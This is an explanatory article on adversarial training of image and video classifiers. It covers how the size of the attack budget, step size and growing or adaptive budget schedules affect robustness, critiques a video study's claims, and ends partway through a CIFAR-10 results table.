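# Attack budgets that grow or adapt during adversarial training, and when smaller ones work better

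## How adversarial training works, and three ways to weaken its attack

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier that does well on ordinary pictures can fail on adversarial examples, which are copies that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that read 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set correctly. A simple attack that could shift each pixel by up to 30% of its range cut that figure to 6.4%. During adversarial training, an algorithm alters the training inputs to raise the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong its predictions are), and the training procedure then adjusts the model to classify the altered inputs correctly.

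The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make to an input. For images, this change is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Budgets usually come in units of 1/255, because image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attack make each value up to 8 units brighter or darker. Training a robust model and testing it each require a choice of budget. It is hard to tell whether the training budget should equal the test budget, which seems the natural choice, or should grow, vary or stay below it.

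### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an input and y its correct label, drawn together from the distribution 𝒟. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel, and the condition under the "max" keeps each change between −ε and +ε. L is the loss, θ is the model's weights, and 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that gives the current model the highest loss, while the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the average of those worst-case losses low. When ε = 0, the attack can't change anything, and the formula becomes that of ordinary training.

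Nobody has access to 𝒟, so practitioners average over a finite training set. For each batch of images, they run an attack against the current weights, compute how the loss on the attacked images depends on the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this procedure if the loss is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximum. With neural networks, neither condition holds exactly. Mądry and colleagues used the procedure anyway and saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily.

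The formula is appealing because if the loss stays small for every perturbation within the budget, no permitted attack can fool the model on the training inputs. This guarantee doesn't cover larger perturbations, and it extends to test images only so far as the training images represent them. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) therefore gives the training and test budgets separate symbols, here ε_train and ε_test. Training lowers a smooth loss, but the paper scores the test by robust error, the share of test inputs for which some perturbation within ε_test produces a wrong label.

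### One step of projected gradient descent

The inner maximisation has no simple solution for a deep network, so an algorithm has to approximate it. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ contains one number for each pixel, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. PGD keeps only the sign, multiplies it by a step size α, and adds the result to the current perturbation. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. (The name says "descent", but an attack climbs the loss.)

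For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size α = 2, on the 0–255 scale. The table shows how one such step changes four invented pixel values.

| Pixel | Clean value | Current change | Gradient | Change after the step | Change after projection | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +3 | +0.004 | +5 | +5 | 105 |
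| B | 150 | −7 | −0.02 | −9 | −8 | 142 |
| C | 200 | +7 | +0.0001 | +9 | +8 | 208 |
| D | 252 | +2 | +0.5 | +4 | +3 | 255 |

Pixel A takes its full step. Pixels B and C would exceed the budget, so the attack clips their changes to −8 and +8. Pixel D stays within the budget but would exceed the maximum pixel value, so the attack clips it to 255. The gradient at D is 5,000 times the gradient at C, but both pixels take a step of 2 before clipping.

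The run usually starts at a random point inside the budget. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the clean image. This takes little compute, but it works well only where the loss is nearly linear across the whole permitted region, which is more likely when ε is small.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at widely separated perturbations with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They therefore advised training a large network against "the strongest possible adversary".

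### A smaller, a poorer or a later attack

Papers on this subject often describe training with "weaker" or "sub-optimal" attacks, but these terms can mean different things. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) uses "sub-optimal" both for a training budget below the test budget and for a step size that fails to maximise the loss at a given budget.

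Lowering ε changes the inner maximisation problem. Even if the attack solves that problem perfectly at 4/255, the model never trains on perturbations of size 8/255, so any robustness it has at 8/255 must carry over from training at 4/255.

Weakening the optimisation means solving the same problem less well, by taking too few steps or steps of an unsuitable size. On their CIFAR-10 model, with the budget fixed at ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. More steps do not always make an attack stronger, however. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations and that the result depends heavily on the step size.

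These two kinds of weakening are easy to confuse in an experiment, because the right step size depends on the budget (Kinfu and Vidal measured this on video). If someone raises ε from 8 to 16 but keeps seven steps of size 2, no pixel can move more than 14 units. An attack that starts from the clean image then never reaches the edge of its budget, and it gains much less strength than the doubled ε suggests. A step of 2ε or more causes a different problem, because it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its permitted range and the attack can't try the values in between. One common remedy is to tie the step size to the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) sets the step size α to a quarter of ε and takes twenty steps, so each pixel can cross its permitted range more than twice at any budget.

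A delayed budget weakens the attack for only part of training. The budget starts at zero or a small value and rises to its target, where it may stay. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proposed a cyclic version, in which the budget repeatedly rises and falls after a warm-up. If the last stretch of training uses the full budget and a good attack, the final objective is the same as in ordinary adversarial training. The delay changes only the path the weights take, including where they are when full-budget training begins. Evidence that budget warm-up helps is therefore not evidence that a permanently smaller budget would help, or vice versa.

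### Why a larger budget raises the worst-case loss, and what that leaves open

A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one permits, and more besides. It follows that for any fixed model and any input, if ε₁ ≤ ε₂, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_1}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_2}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Every perturbation allowed at ε₁ is also allowed at the larger budget ε₂, so the worst-case loss on an input is at least as high at ε₂. The same holds for the loss averaged over inputs. It also holds when the best weights are chosen for each budget, because the best weights for ε₂ have no higher a loss at ε₁, and the best weights for ε₁ do at least as well there. Liu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the set of weights that classify an example correctly under every permitted perturbation shrinks or stays the same as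 ε grows.

All this assumes the attack is exact. With PGD, the measured loss can fall as ε rises because the search is less effective. Even with an exact attack, the inequality compares a single model under two attacks, but choosing a training budget requires comparing models trained with different budgets under the same attack.

Suppose a model trained at 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 60% at a test budget of 4/255 and 45% at 8/255, while a model trained at 8/255 has 55% and 42%. Each model does worse at the larger test budget, as the inequality requires, but the model trained at 4/255 still has higher robust accuracy at 8/255. This result is consistent with the argument about nested sets, though the argument doesn't make it likely.

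Suppose the goal is the lowest worst-case loss on the training images at a budget of 8/255, and both the attack and the outer minimisation are perfect. Training at the matched budget of 8/255 then achieves this by definition, and a model trained at any other budget can at best tie. So if a smaller training budget does better in practice, the cause must be some departure from this ideal. In practice, the test uses new images, it counts errors whereas training lowers a smooth loss, and both the attack and the training procedure are approximate. Clarysse and colleagues prove that the first difference can be enough, since for certain attacks and small training sets, robust error on new data rises with the training budget.

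A budget can also be too large for any classifier to withstand. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Networks with limited capacity can fail at much smaller budgets. Some of the small networks they trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every input, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

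### What "generalises better" can mean

The claim that a weaker training attack "generalises better" means, in its narrowest sense, that it produces a smaller generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on test data. Liu and colleagues note that this gap tends to be much larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that gives the same answer to every input has almost no gap. The gap can also widen while the model improves. Kinfu and Vidal saw it grow throughout a run with a rising budget, and that run produced better robust accuracy than their fixed-budget training did.

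Someone who expects attacks of a known size cares about robust accuracy on test data at ε_test. A claim that a smaller training budget produces a more robust model should mean that the smaller budget raises this accuracy against the same test attack.

A third use of the phrase concerns performance on data other than the attacked images the model was trained for. The most common example is clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test inputs. On CIFAR-10, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that recent methods have narrowed this gap but that it remains substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Training with a smaller budget is closer to ordinary training, so a gain in clean accuracy is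 the least surprising benefit it could bring. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged, but raising clean accuracy doesn't necessarily raise robust accuracy.

This category also includes perturbations measured in a different norm or confined to part of the image. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) cautions that a model trained to withstand PGD may not hold up against other attacks. The evidence on other norms is mixed. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model only on ℓ∞ attacks, and it kept considerable resistance to attacks bounded by the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) says that ℓ∞ training provides limited robustness under other distance measures.

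### Measuring robustness

To measure robust accuracy, a tester attacks every test image at ε_test and counts those that the model still classifies correctly. Durgule's protocol is typical of current practice with PGD. It uses twenty steps and three random restarts, counts the model as failing on an image if any restart succeeds, and also reports clean accuracy. The result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed one may only mean that the attack searched badly. A weak test attack can therefore make the model look more robust than it is.

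An attack overstates a model's robustness most when the model's gradients give it no useful direction, a condition known as gradient masking. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, can cause this unintentionally. When a model assigns its chosen class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the pixel. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any classifications. Croce and Hein did this with a published CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy PGD had barely reduced, and the attack began to work.

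Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. Adversarial training with PGD was among the exceptions. They also listed warning signs:

- single-step attacks do better than repeated ones;
- attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than attacks with it;
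- an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss;
- a larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

The last sign follows from the inequality about nested budgets. If robust accuracy stays flat as ε_test grows, the attack is suspect. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases of masking and so are not a conclusive test.

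Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to take the tuning out of the tester's hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best perturbation so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other aims at particular wrong classes and uses a variant of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is

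$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where the z values are the model's raw outputs (logits), z_y belongs to the correct class, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third largest. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, which removes the rounding problem just described. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients at all.

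The variety matters because an attack can fail completely on one model and work well on another. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the version with the new loss. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Models with properly executed adversarial training lost far less accuracy. The public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

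Even modest corrections can reverse a ranking. Ding and colleagues (2020), whose method sets a separate training budget for each example, had reported 47.18%, slightly above that model, but AutoAttack lowered their result to 41.44%, clearly below it. The two models differ in more than their budgets, so this comparison doesn't show whether per-example budgets help. But a lead of a point or two means little when it is measured only with PGD. Single-step training can fail more severely through catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a single-step method that keeps 43.17% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 0.00% at 12/255.

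*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, still uses AutoAttack as its standard attack, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. The leaderboard's maintainers invite attacks tailored to particular defences as well, because a fixed set of attacks can also overestimate robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes this problem in defences that add dummy classes to the model's outputs. AutoAttack counts moving an input into a dummy class as a success, although this does not harm the defended system. Most variations on the training budget don't change the classifier's design, so AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum test for them.

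### The matched-budget default

The usual practice is to train at the same budget as the test, so ε_train = ε_test. It goes back to Mądry and colleagues (2018), who trained and tested their MNIST model at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and their CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. Clarysse and colleagues call the matched budget standard practice when the tester knows the form of the attack in advance.

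The case for training at the test budget rests mainly on the min-max formula. If the aim is a low worst-case loss at 8/255, training should minimise that loss. The original paper's experiments support this less than its influence might suggest. Clarysse and colleagues cite it as showing that robust error rises sharply when ε_train is smaller than ε_test. But Mądry and colleagues used one training budget for each dataset, then attacked the finished models at a range of test budgets. Accuracy held steady or improved below the training budget, and on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that budget. This is good evidence that a model trained at 0.3 should not face much larger attacks. It doesn't show how a CIFAR-10 model trained at 4/255 or 12/255 would have fared at 8/255, because they did not report training one.

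## A video study that compares fixed, adapted and growing budgets

In a 2022 workshop paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Kinfu and Vidal trained models on video clips, rather than photographs, with budgets below and above the test budget. They also tried budgets that changed during training. In the abstract, they write that a smaller training budget "leads to a more robust performance at test time", but most of their results contradict this. They found a larger gain from raising the budget as training went on, though the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations for that gain.

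### The network and the strongest attack

The model names the action in a clip, such as skiing. The clips come from UCF101, a dataset of 13,320 videos showing 101 actions, with 9,537 for training and 3,783 for testing. Kinfu and Vidal used 3D ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network whose filters cover several neighbouring frames at once. They trained it on Kinetics-700, a collection of more than 650,000 videos in 700 categories, then fine-tuned it on UCF101, where it reached a clean accuracy of 92.3%. PGD with a budget of 4 (on the 0–255 scale) cut its accuracy to 2.65%.

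To find the best step size α for PGD on video, Kinfu and Vidal attacked the ordinarily trained model with many combinations of step size and number of steps, and recorded the loss that each one reached. Only a narrow range of step sizes came close to the highest loss. Smaller steps made the attack very weak, larger ones also lost strength, and beyond 2ε the loss stopped changing. They then found the best step size for a series of budgets between 1 and 12 and fitted a line to the results:

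$$\hat{\alpha}\approx 0.2\,(\varepsilon+1)$$

This tuned step is 1.0 for a budget of 4, 1.8 for a budget of 8 and 2.6 for a budget of 12. The study uses it for every test attack when comparing training budgets. After ten epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training at a budget of 8, no other step size did better, but a wider range did equally well. Step size therefore probably matters most early in training, when the model has little resistance to attacks.

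### Testing the claim about smaller budgets

Kinfu and Vidal trained five models with fixed budgets. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the ordinarily trained model for comparison.

| Training budget | Training step size | Clean | ε_test = 4 | ε_test = 8 | ε_test = 12 | ε_test = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 92.3 | 2.65 | 2.38 | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| 4 | ε | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
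| 8 | ε | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| 12 | ε | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| 8 | tuned (1.8) | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 9.39 |
| 8 | half of tuned (0.9) | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 8.22 |

Three of these runs set the step size equal to the budget, so they differ only in budget size. At a test budget of 8, training at 8 scored 23.3%, training at 4 scored 19.9% and training at 12 scored 17.8%. The matched budget beat the smaller one by 3.4 points, or about 129 test clips. At a test budget of 4, the matched budget led again, but only by 40.5% to 39.9%. A smaller budget beat the matched one only at a test budget of 12, where training at 8 scored 13.6% and training at 12 scored 13.5%, a difference of about four clips.

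The claim in the abstract needs another comparison, because the runs differ in step size as well as budget. At a test budget of 8, training with a budget of 4 gave 19.9% robust accuracy, while training with a budget of 8 and the tuned step size gave 13.9%. But keeping the training budget at 8 and changing only the step size, from 1.8 to 8, raised robust accuracy from 13.9% to 23.3%. These results support a detuned step size but not a smaller budget. In the body of the paper, Kinfu and Vidal likewise recommend matching the training budget to the test budget, when it is known, and using a sub-optimal step size. As expected, a smaller budget gave higher clean accuracy.

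Raising the step size above its tuned value has a very different effect from lowering it. When the step size and the budget are both 8, an attack that starts from the clean clip reaches the edge of its budget in one step but searches coarsely, because it can change each pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8.

Steps of 0.9 cause the opposite problem, since an attack needs nine of them to reach the edge of a budget of 8. Kinfu and Vidal don't report how many steps their training attacks took. If they took five, no value could have moved by more than 4.5, and the run with a budget of 8 would in effect have trained at 4.5. Its results are similar to those of training at 4, with 72.9% against 70.1% on clean clips, 40.0% against 40.5% at a test budget of 4, and 19.5% against 19.9% at 8. The similarity doesn't prove that the attacks fell short of the budget, but it makes halving the step size a poor test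 of optimisation quality alone.

### Why the tuned step did so badly

Training with the tuned step seems to have failed. Its clean accuracy was 28.8%, while the runs with smaller and larger steps at the same budget reached 72.9% and 64.1%. A strong training attack often lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but it should also increase robustness. This run had the lowest robust accuracy of all five at a test budget of 8, even though it had the advantage of being tested with the same step size used in its training.

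Accuracy on the attacked training clips would help explain the failure, but Kinfu and Vidal plot training accuracy only for their rising schedule. If training accuracy in the failed run was also low, the model never fitted the strong attacks, perhaps because training used them at full strength from the first epoch. If it was high, the model's robustness did not generalize to new clips.

Other work shows that the tuned step does not always ruin training. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) trained the same type of network on UCF101 with a fixed budget of 4/255 and five attack steps. Their model had 78.6% accuracy on clean clips and 49.0% under PGD. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020), which takes its attack settings from that study, gives the step size as 1/255, exactly the fitted rule's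 value for a budget of 4/255. In that paper, adversarial training raised the PGD accuracy of a smaller network, 3D ResNet-18, from 2.56% to 33.94%.

So the tuned step works well enough at a budget of 4. Kinfu and Vidal tried it only at 8. Either strong attacks become too hard to train on somewhere between those budgets, or something else about their training settings was at fault.

### Drawing the budget from an adapted distribution

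A defender who doesn't know the test budget has no single value to match. For this case Kinfu and Vidal propose Adaptive AT (for "adversarial training"), which draws a budget at random for each batch of clips. In their experiment the possible budgets were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The simplest scheme would choose each one equally often, but they argue that the resulting model could be robust to some attacks and weak against others. Instead, every ten epochs they reset the probabilities in proportion to the model's current losses:

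$$P(\varepsilon_i)=\frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}$$

Here L_i is the total loss on training clips under attack at budget ε_i. The probabilities start at random values. Each reset takes a lot of computation, because the procedure has to attack the clips at every budget on the list to measure the losses.

An invented example with four budgets shows how the rule works.

| Budget | Current loss | Probability | Budget × probability |
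|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.3125 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 0.4375 | 5.25 |

The losses add up to 8, so a budget of 12 has a probability of 3.5/8, or about 44%, and only one batch in sixteen consists of clean clips. The mean budget is 8.5, compared with 6 if all four budgets were equally likely.

The bias towards large budgets doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With an exact attack, the loss can't fall as the budget grows, so a larger budget is never less likely to be sampled than a smaller one. The mean budget is therefore at least as large as under uniform sampling, and larger whenever the losses differ.

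The tilt toward larger budgets can also increase as the model improves. Suppose further training lowers the four losses to 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0. The mean budget still rises from 8.5 to 9.8, because the losses at small budgets fell by a larger proportion. Halving every loss would leave the probabilities unchanged. Adaptive AT can therefore behave somewhat like a rising schedule, although the rule doesn't guarantee it. The rule also has no safeguard against a budget that is too large for the model to learn. The loss there would stay high, so the rule would keep giving that budget a high probability.

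### Adapted, rising and falling budgets compared

The other proposal, Curriculum AT, raises the budget in stages from 0 to 12. Kinfu and Vidal distinguish it from an earlier curriculum for images, which increased the number of attack steps at a fixed budget. They also ran the schedule in reverse, from 12 down to 0. All the runs in the next table set the step size equal to the current budget. The row for a fixed budget of 12 comes from their earlier comparison. It is a relevant baseline because the adapted and rising runs both include budgets up to 12.

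| Training budget | Clean | ε_test = 4 | ε_test = 8 | ε_test = 12 | ε_test = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Fixed at 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Adapted, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Rising, 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Falling, 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.61 | 5.40 |

Training with the adapted distribution instead of a fixed budget of 8 raised accuracy by 5.1 points at a test budget of 12 and by 5.4 points at 15, but lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting the probabilities, because a uniform draw from the same list would also have exposed the model to budgets of 10 and 12, which the fixed run never used. Kinfu and Vidal discuss uniform sampling but give no result for it.

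The rising schedule did better than the adapted distribution in every column. Compared with a fixed budget of 8, it gained 5.9 points at a test budget of 8 and 7.4 at 12, but lost 3 points on clean clips. The rising schedule reached a budget of 12 while the baseline stayed at 8, but exposure to larger attacks alone is unlikely to explain the gains. A run trained at a fixed budget of 12 throughout did worse than the rising schedule by 11.4 points at a test budget of 8, 7.5 at 12 and 26.8 on clean clips.

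However, the run fixed at 12 is a weak baseline, because its clean accuracy of 34.3% is not much better than that of the run that seems to have failed. The rising schedule may have helped by getting the network through a difficult early stage. If so, a lower learning rate or a longer run at a fixed budget might also help. Kinfu and Vidal did not report a schedule that rises from 0 to 8, which would have been a fairer comparison with the fixed budget of 8.

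Lo and Patel's results add to this doubt. Their fixed-budget model scored 49.0% at a test budget of 4, compared with 42.2% for the rising schedule. The test attacks may not be equally strong, and Kinfu and Vidal describe Lo and Patel's experiments as limited to weak attacks. But clean accuracy doesn't depend on the test attack, and Lo and Patel's model also led on that measure, by 78.6% to 61.1%. It did so even though their ordinarily trained network was slightly less accurate than Kinfu and Vidal's. Better tuning might have made the fixed-budget baselines much harder to beat.

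The reversed schedule looks like a good control because it covers the same range of budgets in the opposite order. Its robust accuracy at a test budget of 8 was 11.5%, against 29.2% for the rising schedule, so the order matters, but the reason is less clear. The last stretch of training may simply have the most influence. The rising run ends with the strongest attacks, while the falling run ends with weak attacks and then clean clips, which gives the network time to lose the robustness it gained earlier.

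Clean accuracy doesn't fit that explanation so well. The falling run reached only 47.8% on clean clips, against 61.1% for the rising one, even though it ended its training on clean clips. Starting at a budget of 12 seems to have done some damage that the easier training afterwards did not repair. This would favour a gentle start, unless the learning rate had by then become too low for the network to recover. A fairer comparison would end both runs the same way, for example with several epochs at a budget of 8.

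Kinfu and Vidal attribute the growing generalisation gap in the run with a rising budget to its stronger attacks. But the budget rose as training went on, and robust overfitting can widen the gap over time even at a fixed budget, so one run isn't enough to separate the two causes.

### Removing perturbations and mixing attack types

The highest scores in the study come from a different kind of defence, in which Kinfu and Vidal placed a generator in front of the classifier. The generator is a network that tries to reconstruct the clean clip from an attacked one. It is trained to keep the pixel-by-pixel error small and to produce clips that another network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. With attacks from the rising schedule and an ordinarily trained classifier, this setup scored 59.8% at a test budget of 8. Generative AT, which trains the generator and classifier together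 at a fixed budget of 8, scored 63.8%.

These numbers are not comparable with the 29.2% from the rising schedule alone because, as Kinfu and Vidal note, the test attack did not target the generator. An attacker who knew about the generator could also compute gradients through it and look for perturbations that survive the cleaning. The two scores also can't be used to compare schedules, because the runs differ in how they train the classifier as well as in their budgets.

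Kinfu and Vidal also applied the adaptive rule to types of attack. They trained on four:

- a one-shot attack that uses the gradient for each frame once;
- an iterative attack that alters frames one at a time, starting with the most important;
- PGD confined to a rectangular patch;
- PGD confined to the border of the frame.

A fifth attack, which makes the video flicker by shifting the colour of whole frames, appeared only in testing. The adaptively trained model kept between 67.5% and 80.2% accuracy on the four attacks used in training, while the ordinary model kept at most 7%. Its clean accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary model. Against flickering it scored 53.1%, and the ordinary model scored 42.3%.

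The gain on flickering is interesting because the model had never trained on it, but the test covered only 100 clips. The study also had no model that drew the four attacks with equal probability, so these results can't show that adapting the probabilities helped. Generative AT scored higher against the one-shot attack (85.1%) than on clean clips (79.3%), which means that the attack was far from the worst case for that model.

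### Missing checks and a partial replication

Kinfu and Vidal did not report repeated training runs, so the variation between runs of the same method is unknown. A lead of 6 or 7 points is larger than ordinary sampling error on 3,783 clips, but the failed run at a budget of 8 shows that a change in settings can change accuracy by much more. They tuned the step size of the PGD test attack, which is better than choosing it arbitrarily, but they did not report the number of steps or restarts, and they did not run AutoAttack. They derived their step-size rule from budgets up to 12, so using it at 15 is an extrapolation.

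The test attack seems to have missed some perturbations that would have fooled the models. The ordinarily trained model, which was not trained to resist attacks, kept 2.65% accuracy at a budget of 4 and 1.89% (about 71 clips) at 15. The resulting error is small for this model but unknown for the others.

The closest thing to a replication comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*. They proposed a faster method and compared it with Kinfu and Vidal's, which they call AAT. They describe AAT as a combination of the adaptive and curriculum approaches but do not specify which schedule they ran. They tested three networks on UCF101 and on HMDB-51, a dataset of about 7,000 videos in 51 classes. The table shows percent accuracy under AutoAttack for AAT and for ordinary adversarial training at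 a fixed budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Fixed, ε_test = 10/255 | AAT, ε_test = 10/255 | Fixed, ε_test = 16/255 | AAT, ε_test = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 3D ResNet-18 | 30.44 | 32.09 | 24.51 | 26.15 |
| UCF101 | 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 24.29 | 29.12 | 16.70 | 21.65 |
| UCF101 | Video Swin Transformer | 27.14 | 27.03 | 22.09 | 20.55 |
| HMDB-51 | 3D ResNet-18 | 11.81 | 11.68 | 10.63 | 11.64 |
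| HMDB-51 | 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.59 | 11.37 | 11.44 | 10.55 |
| HMDB-51 | Video Swin Transformer | 11.81 | 14.24 | 11.00 | 10.48 |

On UCF101, AAT gained almost 5 points on one network and under 2 on another. In the other settings it was mostly level or slightly behind. The fixed-budget models had less than 19% clean accuracy on HMDB-51, which left little room for a difference to appear. Wang and colleagues also averaged accuracy over nine other video attacks, and AAT was ahead in three of the six settings and behind in the other three.

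All the test budgets here exceed 8/255, where Kinfu and Vidal found their largest gains, so this is a much weaker result than theirs. But the schedule is uncertain and the evaluation has problems, so it doesn't cleanly refute their finding. Under PGD at 10/255, the fixed-budget 3D ResNet-18 scored 26.42% on HMDB-51, well above its clean accuracy of 15.72%, which can't happen with a competent attack. The AutoAttack scores, at least, are all below clean accuracy.

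Comparing figures across these papers is risky. Wang and colleagues' fixed-budget 3D ResNet-18 kept 28.24% accuracy on UCF101 under AutoAttack at 12/255. Kinfu and Vidal's much deeper network, trained at the same budget, kept 13.6% at that attack size under PGD alone, although its clean accuracy was far higher. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *VCR-Bench*, attribute such difficulties to scattered and incompatible implementations. Frame sampling, preprocessing and the way a system combines predictions from several clips can all change a video model's measured robustness. Their benchmark standardises these choices, but its ten defences all transform or purify the input. It includes no adversarially trained models, so it doesn't yet test adapted or rising budgets.

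## Image models trained at one budget and tested at others

The fixed-budget runs on UCF101 covered only three budgets, and one run seems to have failed. Experiments on still images cover more budgets and have clearer results. Training at a budget below the test budget makes a model less robust to the same kind of attack, while training somewhat above it often makes the model more robust. Models trained with smaller budgets do better on tests without an attacker, such as blurred or noisy photographs and many new classification tasks.

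### What a budget sweep can isolate

In a budget sweep, researchers train several copies of a network, each at one constant budget, and attack every copy at several test budgets. Comparing the copies at the same test budget shows the effect of the training budget, because the network, the data and the test attack are the same. Testing a single model at several budgets, as Mądry and colleagues did, shows only how quickly it fails as attacks grow.

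Even a full sweep doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training budget. It usually uses the same learning rate and number of epochs for every model, though these may suit some budgets better than others. Robust overfitting may also start at different times for different budgets, so the choice of when to stop training can affect the ranking. And a network large enough to learn at 4/255 may be too small to learn at 12/255.

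### Thirteen training budgets on CIFAR-10

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every whole-number budget from 0 to 12, in units of 1/255, and a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, at the even budgets only. They set the step size of the training attack to a quarter of the budget. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 at the even training budgets. The test attack is PGD with twenty steps, and the last row is for images with ordinary damage such as noise and blur.

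| Test | Trained at 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.58 | 88.79 | 88.09 | 86.35 | 84.63 | 83.32 | 83.50 |
| PGD, ε_test = 2 | 18.15 | 77.85 | 79.08 | 77.77 | 76.69 | 74.13 | 71.01 |
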